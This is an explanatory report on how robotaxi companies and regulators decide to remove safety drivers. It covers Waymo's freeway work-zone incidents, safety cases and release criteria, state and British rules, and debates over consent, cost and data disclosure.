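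Without such an instruction, a supervised test mainly shows what happens when the car fails to ask for help and the driver notices. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car does not detect that it should ask a person for help. His example is cars from two companies that drove into freshly poured concrete because the construction markings were not similar enough to those in their training data. During the blackout, by contrast, many cars asked for help when they could probably have continued without it. Waymo had to make its cars ask less often at traffic lights that had lost power, but cars that drive into water or concrete need to ask for help, or stop, sooner.

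### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened its freeway service to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In April and May 2026, several of its cars in Arizona and California failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up as it drove through a construction zone with police behind it, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die.

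In May Waymo paused freeway rides in the four markets where it then offered them, including Miami. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the recall report describes more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. Waymo made changes and resumed freeway rides later in the year.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day on Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The agency cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", in particular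 to construction workers, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports.

Waymo correctly pointed out that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. But three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which is a warning that would not show up in a crash count. Cars running the same software are more likely to repeat a mistake than different human drivers are, so a single badly marked closure can endanger the same workers several times in one night.

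The move to freeways was probably the main cause of the construction-zone failures. Freeway closures have their own layouts, and cars approach them much faster than closures on city streets. The lack of a driver did not cause the failures, but it made them more dangerous because nobody on board could take over as the car approached the workers. A supervised car would probably have headed for the same cones, and its driver would have steered away. The cars' response to a traffic break could also have been tested with a driver on board, since the highway patrol could stage one on a closed road.

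Waymo's changes after May did not prevent the November incidents. The changes may not have covered that kind of work zone, or they may have made such mistakes rarer without eliminating them. In the second case, Waymo could have believed in good faith that the fix worked, because a short test would probably have included no failures.

### Finding a fault and confirming a fix

After the ban, Waymo also restricted freeway service in its other markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Cruise did much the same in 2023, when it sent its software fix to its supervised fleet while its driverless cars were off the road. Waymo was partly forced into this, because California had forbidden driverless testing. Still, both companies could keep working without driverless cars on the affected roads, which supports Koopman's claim that safety drivers need not slow down development.

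Supervised testing is a good way to find faults like the one in the construction zones. Testers can look up planned closures and drive through them repeatedly, and a specialist can take over before the car reaches any workers. Supervised testing can also confirm that some fixes work.

Suppose Waymo's cars had been entering closed work zones once every 200,000 freeway miles. By the rule of three, the company would need 600,000 miles without entering one to show that the new software was better, and six million to show that it was at least ten times better. If 100 supervised cars each drove 300 freeway miles a day, the first test would take 20 days and the second 200. On routes with ten times as many work zones, the second would also take 20 days. The company would have to count every takeover in which the car would otherwise have entered the closure, but it could identify these in simulation,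 because cones, like parked buses, are easy to simulate.

This would confirm the fix only for the kinds of closure that the testers chose. Highway crews set up new layouts every night, and a driverless fleet meets many that the testers didn't think to include. The November incidents showed that the earlier fix was inadequate. That was useful to learn, but Waymo learned it by sending cars with nobody at the wheel toward people working on the road. A longer supervised test might have revealed the same thing at much lower risk.

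Normal supervised road tests cannot verify some fixes. Cruise's safety drivers could have driven for years without confirming that the car now stays stopped after running someone over, because they would have taken control first. The company relied on simulation to conclude that the updated car would have remained stationary. Waymo cannot use a supervised fleet to test whether its remote centers will keep up in the next blackout unless that fleet is nearly as large as the driverless one and its drivers are willing to wait in the intersections.

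The first view therefore holds for most faults in how a car perceives and responds to the road ahead. The second is right about what the car does from the point where a safety driver would have stepped in. Closed courses and drills can also reveal much of that behavior if someone thinks of the situation in advance, so driverless operation adds the most information about situations nobody anticipated.

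| Kind of knowledge | Does supervised testing yield it? | Does driverless testing add to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the car recognizes school buses, floods and work zones | Yes, if testers seek them out and replay the takeovers | Mainly by meeting versions that nobody thought to test |
| What the car does after a crash | Rarely, because the driver takes over; simulation and closed courses can show it | Yes, but people may get hurt |
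| Whether remote advice is correct and the car uses it safely | Yes, if the driver waits for the advice | Yes, in more varied situations |
| Whether remote staff can cope when many cars need help at once | No, but artificial requests can test this | Yes, once the fleet is large |
| Whether police and firefighters can deal with an empty car | No, but joint drills can reveal many problems | Yes, including in real emergencies |
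| Whether a fix works in known situations | Usually, unless the driver would take over before it matters | Little, for most faults |
| How often rare failures still occur after a fix | Only if testers can find enough of the situations | Yes, over many miles |
| How often the car crashes with nobody at the wheel | Only as a forecast | Yes, but slowly for serious crashes |

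## How do developers and regulators decide that the driver can come out?

Before a company removes the safety driver, it should have good evidence that the car can drive alone. The first time, none of that evidence can come from driverless miles on public roads, so the company has to rely on supervised driving, simulation, closed-course tests and engineering analysis. It usually combines these in a safety case, which Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe in *Building a credible case for safety* as a formal explanation of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver.

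No federal agency approves the decision to remove the driver. NHTSA has for years invited companies to submit safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary, and the agency neither approves nor comments on them, according to the law firm Covington. The company therefore makes the decision, along with a state regulator in some states.

### What a safety case contains

The best-known standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which the American safety organization UL first published in 2020. It asks for claims about the vehicle, arguments that support them, evidence behind the arguments, and an assessor who is independent of the engineers. It does not set a crash rate for the car to beat or a number of test miles. A small part of a safety case might look like this:

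| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 45 mph, the car avoids pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks at least as well as an attentive human driver |
| Argument | The test crossings are typical of those the car will meet, and the simulator's results match those on a real road |
| Evidence | Thousands of simulated crossings, closed-course runs with a moving dummy, and replayed takeovers |
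| Independent review | Did any of the pedestrians push a bicycle? Were any of the tests at night? |

The reviewer looks for ways the argument could fail even if all the evidence is correct. Uber could not have supported this claim in 2018, because it had not designed its car to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Anyone who tried to gather the evidence for it would have found that gap without a test drive.

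The method works less well when nobody thinks to make a necessary claim. Cruise could have shown that its cars responded properly to frontal and side impacts, and its safety case would have looked complete even if nobody had asked what the car does when a person is underneath it.

### Waymo's release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public account of how a company decides to remove the driver. It lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses before it approves a release for driverless operation. The industry usually defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that some risk will remain.

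| Criterion | What Waymo looks at |
|---|---|
| System safety | What could go wrong with the parts, the software and the operation, and whether engineers have dealt with each risk above a set target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the system, and how much harm that could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the release passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How the car does in conflicts that other people start, compared with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road |
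| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, slows traffic or gets stranded |
| Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity situations | How the car does where serious injury is likely, and how often engineers still discover new situations of this kind |
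| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each known bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed every remaining risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | What cars already in service are doing, and whether Waymo should suspend some of them |

The predicted collision rate comes partly from counterfactual simulation. It is also sensible to track how often engineers discover new dangerous situations, because this gives some idea of how many remain unknown. But the discovery rate falls both when there are fewer left to find and when testers stop looking.

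Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first settle which measures to use and then agree on minimum benchmarks. Until then, two companies could both adopt all twelve criteria, yet one could require a predicted injury rate a fifth of the human rate while the other accepted a rate just below the human one. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

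Three groups inside Waymo share the decision. The specialists responsible for each method propose targets and report how the release performed. A committee of senior leaders reviews their reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that has just missed them, but the same board approves both the targets and the release. A separate team writes the safety case and another reviewer checks it for bias, but they also work inside the company.

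The board weighs the criteria together, and no single one has formal priority. That makes some sense, because adding a cybersecurity risk to a crash rate wouldn't give a meaningful total. But managers under pressure could let several good results outweigh a poor one, though Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked releases.

The blackout in San Francisco shows the limits of such a list. Seven months earlier, Waymo had published a criterion for improper stops and stranded cars that takes the planned size of the fleet into account. The cars still overwhelmed the remote agents. Either nobody had tested the release against a large outage, or the test had been too mild.

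### Deciding how far to go

Waymo's board also decides how to release the software. The board can exclude driving in dense fog, start with part of the fleet, or cap the miles the cars may drive in each city, which limits the harm if the engineers are wrong.

Suppose developers and regulators are 90% sure that a release will cause 0.05 serious-injury crashes per million miles, but see a 10% chance that a hidden fault raises the rate to one per million. The expected rate is then 0.145 per million miles. That means about a 1 in 70 chance of a serious-injury crash over 100,000 miles, and one or two expected crashes over ten million. A release that would be reckless to run for ten million miles could therefore be acceptable if its mileage is capped at 100,000.

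The cap does not lower the risk to a pedestrian in front of one of the cars, since the risk per mile is the same. The first 100,000 miles would not reliably reveal the fault either, because the faulty version would have about a 90% chance of finishing them without a serious crash. Engineers have to watch for minor crashes and near misses instead.

Waymo has said since at least 2020 that it compares its cars' performance after a release with what it expected (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). If the company published its predicted crash rate before each release and the actual rate afterward, outsiders could judge how accurate its forecasts are without seeing its code.

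### How Nuro, Tesla and Aurora took the driver out

Nuro, Tesla and Aurora all removed the person at the controls in stages, but the stages were different.

| | Nuro | Tesla | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Lucid SUV | Model Y | Heavy truck |
| Main step before | Supervised tests from December 2025, plus closed-course runs with nobody aboard | Passenger service with safety monitors from June 2025 | Supervised freight runs in Texas |
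| First driverless operation | November 2026, in four towns south of San Francisco | January 2026, in Austin | Spring 2025, between Dallas and Houston |
| Employees close by | Due to ride as passengers | In following cars, at first | An observer in the cab |
| State permit needed at the time | Yes | No | No |

Nuro followed the most conventional sequence. Electrek reports that from April 2026, Uber employees could order rides in the Lucid cars with safety drivers at the wheel. In May, Nuro received a driverless permit covering Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day and night, at up to 45 mph. It did not start using the permit on public roads until late November, so Nuro seems to have decided to hold the cars back longer than the state required.

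On a closed course in Las Vegas, Nuro ran cars with nobody aboard through situations such as pedestrians crossing and other drivers failing to yield, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). This step can reveal mistakes that a safety driver would prevent by taking over, because the car has to handle each situation alone and engineers can let it hit a dummy. But the engineers choose the situations, and a driver who cuts the car off at an agreed point is easier to deal with than one who does it by accident. To judge the results, an outsider would need to know how many runs the cars failed and what Nuro counted as a pass.

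In *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, Kothari writes that the more than 100 cars in the driverless tests have newer hardware and software than those in the previous phase. If Nuro upgraded them well before November and kept the safety drivers in for a while, it had direct evidence about the new version, but if it made the changes at the last moment, most of the supervised miles are evidence about a somewhat different car.

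Nuro plans to let employees ride next, and the public after that. The launch has slipped from late 2026 to early 2027. Its operations chief, Andrew Chapin, told Axios that the company needed to refine the product and get its final permits, and called the delay insubstantial. According to InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*, a separate permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission lets Nuro carry passengers only with a safety monitor aboard. Testing the cars empty before carrying passengers protects passengers better than pedestrians, who are exposed to the cars from the first driverless tests.

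Tesla removed the monitors from a few of its Austin robotaxis in January 2026 and kept them in most of the others for months. People in the city saw other Teslas following some of the unmonitored cars. An escort keeps other drivers from being directly behind the robotaxi, where they might hit it. Because robotaxis are so often hit from behind, escorted miles are likely to look safer than they should and ought to be counted separately.

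Tesla had cars with and without monitors in the same city, so it could have run a randomized comparison to measure what the monitors contributed, but it hasn't published figures for one. The driverless mileage totals it has announced come from after the monitors left the cars, so they can't be used to tell why Tesla thought in January that the cars were ready.

Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for this because the truck contained prototype parts. He said that Aurora did not consider the observer necessary for safety and that the observer would not operate the truck. Late in 2025, the company said it would drop the observer in 2026, when it moved to trucks made by International.

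An observer in the driver's seat makes the record harder to interpret. The observer may have orders not to drive, but most people would take over if the truck drifted toward a barrier. If the observer never touched the controls, the miles are as good as driverless ones for judging the software, provided Aurora reports every time an observer did intervene. They are less useful for learning how the company handles a breakdown with nobody in the cab.

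Aurora has also published the structure and topics of its safety case. This shows which claims the company thinks it has to support, but not how strong the evidence for each is.

### What California requires

Under California's April 2026 rules, a company must test with safety drivers, then without them, before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each step has a minimum mileage. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes lower minimums for low-speed vehicles, such as campus shuttles.

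| Minimum miles | Light vehicles | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver, before driverless testing | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless, before deployment | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| With a safety driver again, before a major change to the driverless permit | 25,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of their first 500,000 miles in other states, on comparable roads. Makers of light vehicles have to drive all of theirs in California, because the DMV considers places like San Francisco too complicated for miles driven elsewhere to be an adequate substitute.

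The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department based the figure of 50,000 supervised miles on what earlier applicants had driven before they received driverless permits. The figure doesn't come from a calculation about crash rates. The department treats it as a minimum sign of experience and promises not to rely on it alone. Nuro drove more than three times the minimum in the last reporting year, though probably mostly in older vehicles.

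The safety case carries more of the weight. Covington counts 14 areas that it has to cover. For the testing permits, the California DMV names five kinds of safety evidence:

- functional safety, which concerns parts that fail
- safety of the intended function, which concerns a system that works as designed when the design isn't good enough
- the safety of the AI, meaning risks peculiar to machine learning
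- cybersecurity
- operational safety

Uber's crash in Tempe shows why functional safety isn't enough: a review that looked only for broken parts would have passed the car.

The DMV first proposed to collect the safety case itself, along with supporting information. After companies objected, it settled for a comprehensive description of the case and of how the evidence supports it, reasoning that the full evidence could be highly technical and very long. The department does not prescribe UL 4600 or any other standard. It can bring in outside experts, who must keep what they read confidential. In its 2025 proposal, it wrote that this approach "preserves the self-certification model", meaning that the company vouches for the car and the state questions the company's account.

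The state department decides how hard to question an application. Under the rules, it "shall approve" a testing application that is "sufficient", but it decides what counts as sufficient. Before deployment, it must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules never define.

### When a change needs a new permit

A company that already has a driverless permit must apply again for any of seven changes: a different level of automation, a new type of road, another make or model of vehicle, a top speed more than 15 mph higher, a new area, new days or hours, or the lifting of a restriction. The DMV had proposed an eighth, changes to how the car interacts with police and firefighters, but dropped it to avoid delaying improvements.

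The company then has to put safety drivers back for the additional miles. If Nuro wanted to take its Lucid cars from 45 mph streets onto freeways, it would have to drive 25,000 supervised miles in the new conditions before testing there without drivers. The rule is sensible given how Waymo's cars fared in freeway construction zones, but 25,000 miles on well-marked freeways could include very few closures.

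New driving software is not among the seven changes, so a company can replace its software without a new permit. The application form does ask for the software version, so that the DMV can track risks by version. The DMV had wanted companies to submit an updated safety case within ten business days of any material change, but it dropped the proposal after they complained that "material" was unclear and the paperwork heavy. It can still ask for a current description at any time.

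This looks like the largest gap in the rules. A company must drive 25,000 more supervised miles to move a service from weekdays to weekends, but none to introduce a new neural network that makes every decision on the road. Requiring a permit for each release would delay urgent fixes, though. Regulators could require one only when a company changes the architecture or much of the training, but someone would then have to define "much", and the DMV has already backed away from defining "material".

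### Texas and Britain

Texas was much more permissive when Tesla and Aurora started there. Neither needed a state permit to remove the driver. Since May 2026, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, has required companies to get state authorization to run driverless vehicles commercially. A company has to state, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. The state can suspend the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

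Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard rather than a required number of test miles. The government must write safety principles designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with permits for smaller passenger services before that.

| | California | Texas | Britain |
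|---|---|---|---|
| Required supervised miles | 50,000 for light vehicles | None | None in the Act |
| Required driverless testing before service | 50,000 miles for light vehicles | None | None in the Act |
| What the company submits | Test data and a description of its safety case | A statement that its vehicles meet the legal conditions | Evidence that the vehicle meets the safety test |
| Legal standard | No "unreasonable risk" | Able to obey traffic law and stop safely after a failure | As safe as careful and competent drivers |

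The British standard is the clearest of the three and probably the hardest to measure. Police records don't identify which drivers are careful and competent, so a company would have to model such drivers, much as Waymo does in its collision avoidance tests. European Union rules also use human driving as the baseline, with the comparison tied to the system's operating domain, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025).

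Companies can choose where to start. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that California had lost considerable ground in trucking to Texas and Arizona before it wrote its truck rules. It's unclear how much safety California's stricter process adds. Cruise held California permits when its car dragged a woman in San Francisco, and so did Waymo when its cars drove into the freeway closure. But California could order both companies to stop, and when it did, it had their applications and test records to examine.

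### What is the driverless stage for?

California's 50,000 driverless miles can't prove that a car is safe, because an average human driver would often drive that far without an injury crash. They could still limit the public's exposure or show whether the company can run cars with nobody in them.

The required mileage is an odd way to limit exposure because it is a minimum, so it doesn't stop a company from driving five million miles under a testing permit. Other rules do more to limit exposure. Companies can't charge fares during testing, which gives them less reason to expand quickly. The permit restricts the cars to certain roads and speeds, and the DMV can now limit a fleet's size or the weather it drives in when safety requires it.

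The more convincing purpose of the driverless stage is to check a company's operations. To get a driverless permit, a company has to describe how it will monitor its cars, what happens if the connection drops and who deals with a car that has stopped. It must also certify that it meets the 30-second limit for answering emergency services. During the driverless stage, the DMV can find out whether these arrangements work. If a car gets stuck once every 5,000 miles, 50,000 miles will produce about ten immobilization reports, which is too few for a precise rate but enough to show whether a company takes an hour to send somebody.

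Miles are a poor unit for this purpose. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish the 50,000-mile stage in five days, perhaps without meeting rain, a big sports event or a fire. Ten cars that each drive 50 miles a day would need more than three months. Companies pointed out in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) that trucks can run almost around the clock because nobody on board needs rest. Ten trucks that each cover 1,000 miles a day would finish their 500,000 miles in 50 days.

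A minimum number of months of testing would give the company and the city more time to find problems, and the state could require drills for firefighters and remote centers during that time. Nuro's tests in Palo Alto will run through part of a winter before the planned launch because of the companies' timetable. With more than 100 cars, the companies could have met the state's mileage requirement within the first week.

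## Why is the practice contested?

California adopted its current rules for removing the driver in April 2026. By the end of September, a union had sued to overturn them and the governor had signed another law on how companies must support their driverless cars. Better data could settle the factual disagreements, such as whether engineers learn faster from driverless miles, but others would remain even if everyone accepted the same crash figures.

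### The people who never agreed to take part

Unlike passengers, pedestrians don't choose to be near a driverless car. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that a road user's exposure to risk should depend on how vulnerable the person is and whether they accepted the risk voluntarily. A pedestrian in a test area is vulnerable and has not accepted the risk. State Senator Dave Cortese says in *No Driver, No Oversight?*, a statement from his office, that Californians should not be "test subjects for unfinished technology".

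Templeton wrote *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. The essay argues for faster development but concedes that cars can kill bystanders, whereas a bad drug harms only the people who take it and aircraft rarely kill anyone on the ground.

The usual reply is that nobody consented to learner drivers either. Templeton points out that we let teenagers drive, although they are among the most dangerous people on the road, because they can't become safe adult drivers any other way. Nor does anyone ask pedestrians about new car models. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that American carmakers certify their own vehicles and that no regulator approves them before sale. (William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami.)

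The comparison to a learner driver works better for supervised testing, where the safety driver acts like an instructor. A driverless test is closer to a teenager's first drive alone, but a state examiner has already watched the teenager drive. In California, the company vouches for its own car and the state questions the company's account. A fleet can also repeat the same mistake many times in one night, whereas a teenager's bad habits are limited to one car. Driverless testing also differs from testing a new car model, which usually still has a person in charge.

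On the other hand, the added risk to any one person is small. Over a 50,000-mile test stage in San Francisco, a car five times as dangerous as a human driver would cause about 1.3 more injury crashes. For each of the city's roughly 800,000 residents, that adds about a 1 in 600,000 chance of being hurt. Pedestrians and people who can't drive would also benefit if the technology worked. United Spinal, a disability organization, joined the industry in opposing Cortese's bill on driverless cars.

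A small risk only partly answers the objection, because people can reasonably object to being part of an experiment even if it is unlikely to hurt them. But no company could ask everyone on a street, so any workable form of consent has to come through government, which leaves open whether the city or the state should decide. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service throughout the city, according to *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of Cortese's bill. The state approved the service that August. A 2024 bill that would have required local permission failed in committee.

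Koopman and Widen also ask whether states should be able to stop a town from keeping tests away from its schools, and whether companies should test prototypes in poor neighborhoods, where injured people may receive less compensation. Crash data can show how much risk a neighborhood bears, but not whether a decision by California's state government counts as the neighborhood's consent.

### Does waiting cost lives?

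The strongest case for taking risks in testing is that human drivers kill so many people. Templeton estimates that delaying safe self-driving cars by a year would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more deaths in the United States.

He assumes a test program whose cars kill one person per million miles, about 80 times the human rate, so they kill 100 people over 100 million miles. He then assumes that mature cars, which kill one person per 500 million miles, later replace a trillion miles of human driving a year. Human drivers would have killed 12,500 people over that distance and the cars kill 2,000, so the cars save 10,500 lives a year, or about 29 a day. The test program would therefore save more lives than it took if it brought the mature fleet forward by just four days.

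The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Cars improve mainly by driving on real roads, because simulators and test tracks are less effective.
- They eventually become five to ten times safer than the average human driver.
- They spread at a fixed pace, so that a year's delay at the start is still a year's delay at the end. If they begin at 0.25% of their final number and double every year, they take about nine years to get there.

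The first assumption, that removing the driver makes the mature fleet arrive sooner, matters most for driverless testing. With a break-even point of four days, many of the numbers could be badly wrong without changing the result. But if removing the driver doesn't make the fleet arrive any sooner, no benefit offsets the deaths.

Templeton calls sending cars out without safety drivers "very risky". He says that well-funded companies can afford safety drivers, and thinks the drivers probably speed up development by recording the car's mistakes. His argument supports more road testing, not the early removal of safety drivers. Anyone who uses it to justify removing them has to show that engineers learn faster from driverless miles than from supervised ones, but most of the faults in Waymo's and Cruise's cars could have been found with a driver aboard.

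Cost may be the best argument for testing without safety drivers. Suppose a safety driver costs $50 an hour and the car averages 15 mph, so each mile costs about $3.30 in wages. Templeton guesses that a car needs 100,000 miles to become fairly competent, another million to improve noticeably and ten million more for the next step. Under these assumptions, the three stages would cost about $330,000, $3.3 million and $33 million in wages. A further 100 million miles would cost about $330 million, which could force even a rich company to drive less. The cost argument is therefore weakest when a company first considers removing the driver, which is also when it knows least about how the car will perform alone.

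A company could test the claim by running supervised and driverless cars on the same routes and counting the new faults found in each group per month and per dollar spent. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

Driverless testing can also delay the industry. Uber stopped all its road tests after the Tempe crash, and Cruise lost its driverless permits after the crash in San Francisco. By Templeton's figures, a crash that delayed the whole industry by a month would lead to about 875 more deaths. He accepts this and counts public backlash among the harms of recklessness.

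In 2017, RAND researchers Kalra and Groves argued against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. In Koopman and Widen's summary, they recommended that companies deploy the cars once they are even 10% safer than people. But that advice applies to cars already known to be safer. When a company first removes the driver, it has only a forecast of the car's safety, and confirming a 10% reduction in deaths would take tens of billions of miles.

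Better evidence on learning speed would settle much, but not all, of this dispute. Koopman and Widen object to the utilitarian case because testing puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones, who may never receive it. Templeton replies that we should ask whether it is moral to raise everyone's risk very slightly for a short time, rather than whether it is moral to kill a few people to save many. Someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one may reject the trade-off even if Templeton's numbers are right.

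### Whose safety counts?

Koopman and Widen agree that driverless cars should be at least as safe as human drivers on average, but they don't think that is enough. They give the example of road deaths falling by half, but with every remaining victim being a child getting on or off a school bus. They also cite the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

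Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. The objection that driverless cars protect their occupants by putting others at greater risk therefore doesn't hold for these two groups, the largest of the vulnerable ones.

Safety is harder to check for smaller groups. Suppose two of the 93 pedestrian injury crashes expected with human drivers would have involved road workers. If Waymo's cars were twice as dangerous to road workers as human drivers are, they would have had four such crashes, and Waymo's total could still be seven. A breakdown of the seven crashes would show whether this had happened. But it wouldn't include harm to a patient whose ambulance was stuck behind a robotaxi, because crash tables don't record that. Koopman and Widen list delays to emergency services among the harms a fair comparison might have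 to count.

They also warn about unfair baselines. A new car with the latest safety equipment, driving on empty streets in good weather, will look safe compared with the average American car, which is about 12 years old and is sometimes driven in snow or by someone drunk. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies about fivefold by road type alone. Automatic emergency braking could even create what they call a "risk subsidy" by compensating for a computer that drives worse than a person would in the same car, which would hide the worse driving.

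Waymo has a good answer to this objection. The company adjusts its benchmark for location, and when Swiss Re compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven ones, the reductions in claims shrank by only two percentage points. The objection is stronger against companies that drive on easier routes and have no published benchmark for those routes.

Their point about negligence is different because average safety figures can't be used to rebut it. A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still responsible for running a red light and killing someone. They write that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the manufacturer held to the same standard when its computer drives in a way that would be negligent for a human driver.

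A state can apply both standards by allowing a fleet on the road because of its average safety record and still making the company pay when one of its cars runs a red light. It is harder to decide whether to ban a fleet that is safer overall but keeps making one dangerous mistake. California imposed such a ban in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after they entered a work zone, though they hit no one. People who care only about total harm would want to know whether Waymo's passengers then switched to more dangerous human-driven cars. Others would think the risk to the workers was enough to justify the ban.

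People also disagree about how much safer than human drivers driverless cars need to be. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues suggesting that the public might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. Waymo's injury crash rate is five to six times lower than the human benchmark.

A new test program hasn't driven enough miles to show how safe its cars are on average. Koopman and Widen would therefore require companies to follow the industry's own safety standards before they have that evidence. One of these, SAE J3018, covers testing with safety drivers. When Koopman and Widen wrote in early 2024, no operating company publicly stated that it followed that standard. Companies often argue that standards stifle innovation. Koopman and Widen reply that the standards require companies to find and address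 hazards, but don't dictate the technology.

### Money and the timetable

Removing the safety driver saves companies wages and gives investors visible proof of progress. Critics worry that companies decide when to do it based on these benefits rather than the safety evidence.

Uber is the clearest documented case of commercial goals weakening supervision. Before the Tempe crash, it cut its staff to one safety driver per car to run more cars. Because it kept that driver, the case does not show commercial pressure to test cars without safety drivers.

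Tesla has used safety claims to impress investors. After its Austin launch, its chief financial officer reportedly said that cars using its Full Self-Driving software were "10x safer" than human-driven ones, and the chair of its board repeated the figure at a shareholder meeting, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Those claims were about the supervised version, which requires an attentive driver, so they don't explain why Tesla removed its safety monitors. Tesla's July 2026 claim of "zero notable incidents" was about driverless cars, but they had driven too few miles for it to be strong evidence of safety.

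No public document appears to show that a company removed its drivers to meet an investors' deadline over its engineers' objections. The companies can also point to times they were cautious, such as when Waymo blocked releases and when Nuro waited six months before using its driverless permit. Aurora moved its observer back to the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, so business partners can push for caution too.

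A serious crash can also destroy a company, which should make managers careful. But if a company will go bankrupt unless it shows progress within a year, its managers may decide they have little to lose by removing the safety driver early.

A vehicle's design can create similar pressure. Humble Robotics, founded in 2025, is building freight trucks with no steering wheel, driver's seat or gas pedal (Los Angeles Times, *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*, 2026). It would need versions with controls to complete the supervised miles that California requires. A company that has already built vehicles no human can drive loses more with every month its software isn't ready.

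If companies published their safety targets before each evaluation, outsiders could see whether one had lowered a target to keep a date.

### Trade secrets and missing miles

Markey and fellow senator Richard Blumenthal wrote the letter to NHTSA on June 16, 2026. They drew on a Reuters investigation to list ways Tesla's figures could exaggerate the safety of its supervised software.

| What Tesla did | Why it flatters the software |
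|---|---|
| Compared its own air-bag crashes with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing | The national category includes many milder crashes |
| Compared its cars with the whole American fleet | The average car is older and has less safety equipment |
| Counted a crash only if the software was on within five seconds of it | NHTSA uses 30 seconds, which catches more late takeovers |
| Relied on data the car sends automatically | A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it |

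More broadly, the senators complain that NHTSA can't check such claims because it doesn't collect mileage. When NHTSA said in its defense that its crash reports are only an early warning, the senators replied that this "confirms the problem". They asked the agency to require every company to report how many vehicles it operates, how far they drive, on what roads and in what conditions, and the methods behind any safety claim it makes publicly. They also want reports of blocked emergency vehicles, traffic violations and sudden stops, and asked why the agency lets Tesla withhold crash details.

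Tesla's worry about competitors may justify withholding software versions or detailed sensor data, but it is a weaker reason to withhold mileage, which Waymo publishes by city without obvious harm. It is also a weak reason to withhold most crash narratives. Rivals who read that a Tesla had driven into a thin metal chain could have checked whether their own cars had the same fault.

Sharing such lessons is important to the case for moving fast. Templeton expects self-driving cars to improve quickly partly because serious mistakes happen in public, where every developer can learn from them. If companies hide the details, each may have to make the same mistakes itself, and the industry will learn less from the same number of test miles.

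Confidential review by outside experts, which the California DMV can already arrange, is a partial compromise. It protects trade secrets and gives the regulator better advice, but it doesn't help residents judge the risk they are bearing. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues on philosophical grounds that companies should share the data their cars collect about the public. Studies could estimate how much disclosure costs a company, but the public still has to decide how much commercial harm to accept in return for the disclosed information.

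### Who pays when a car gets stuck?

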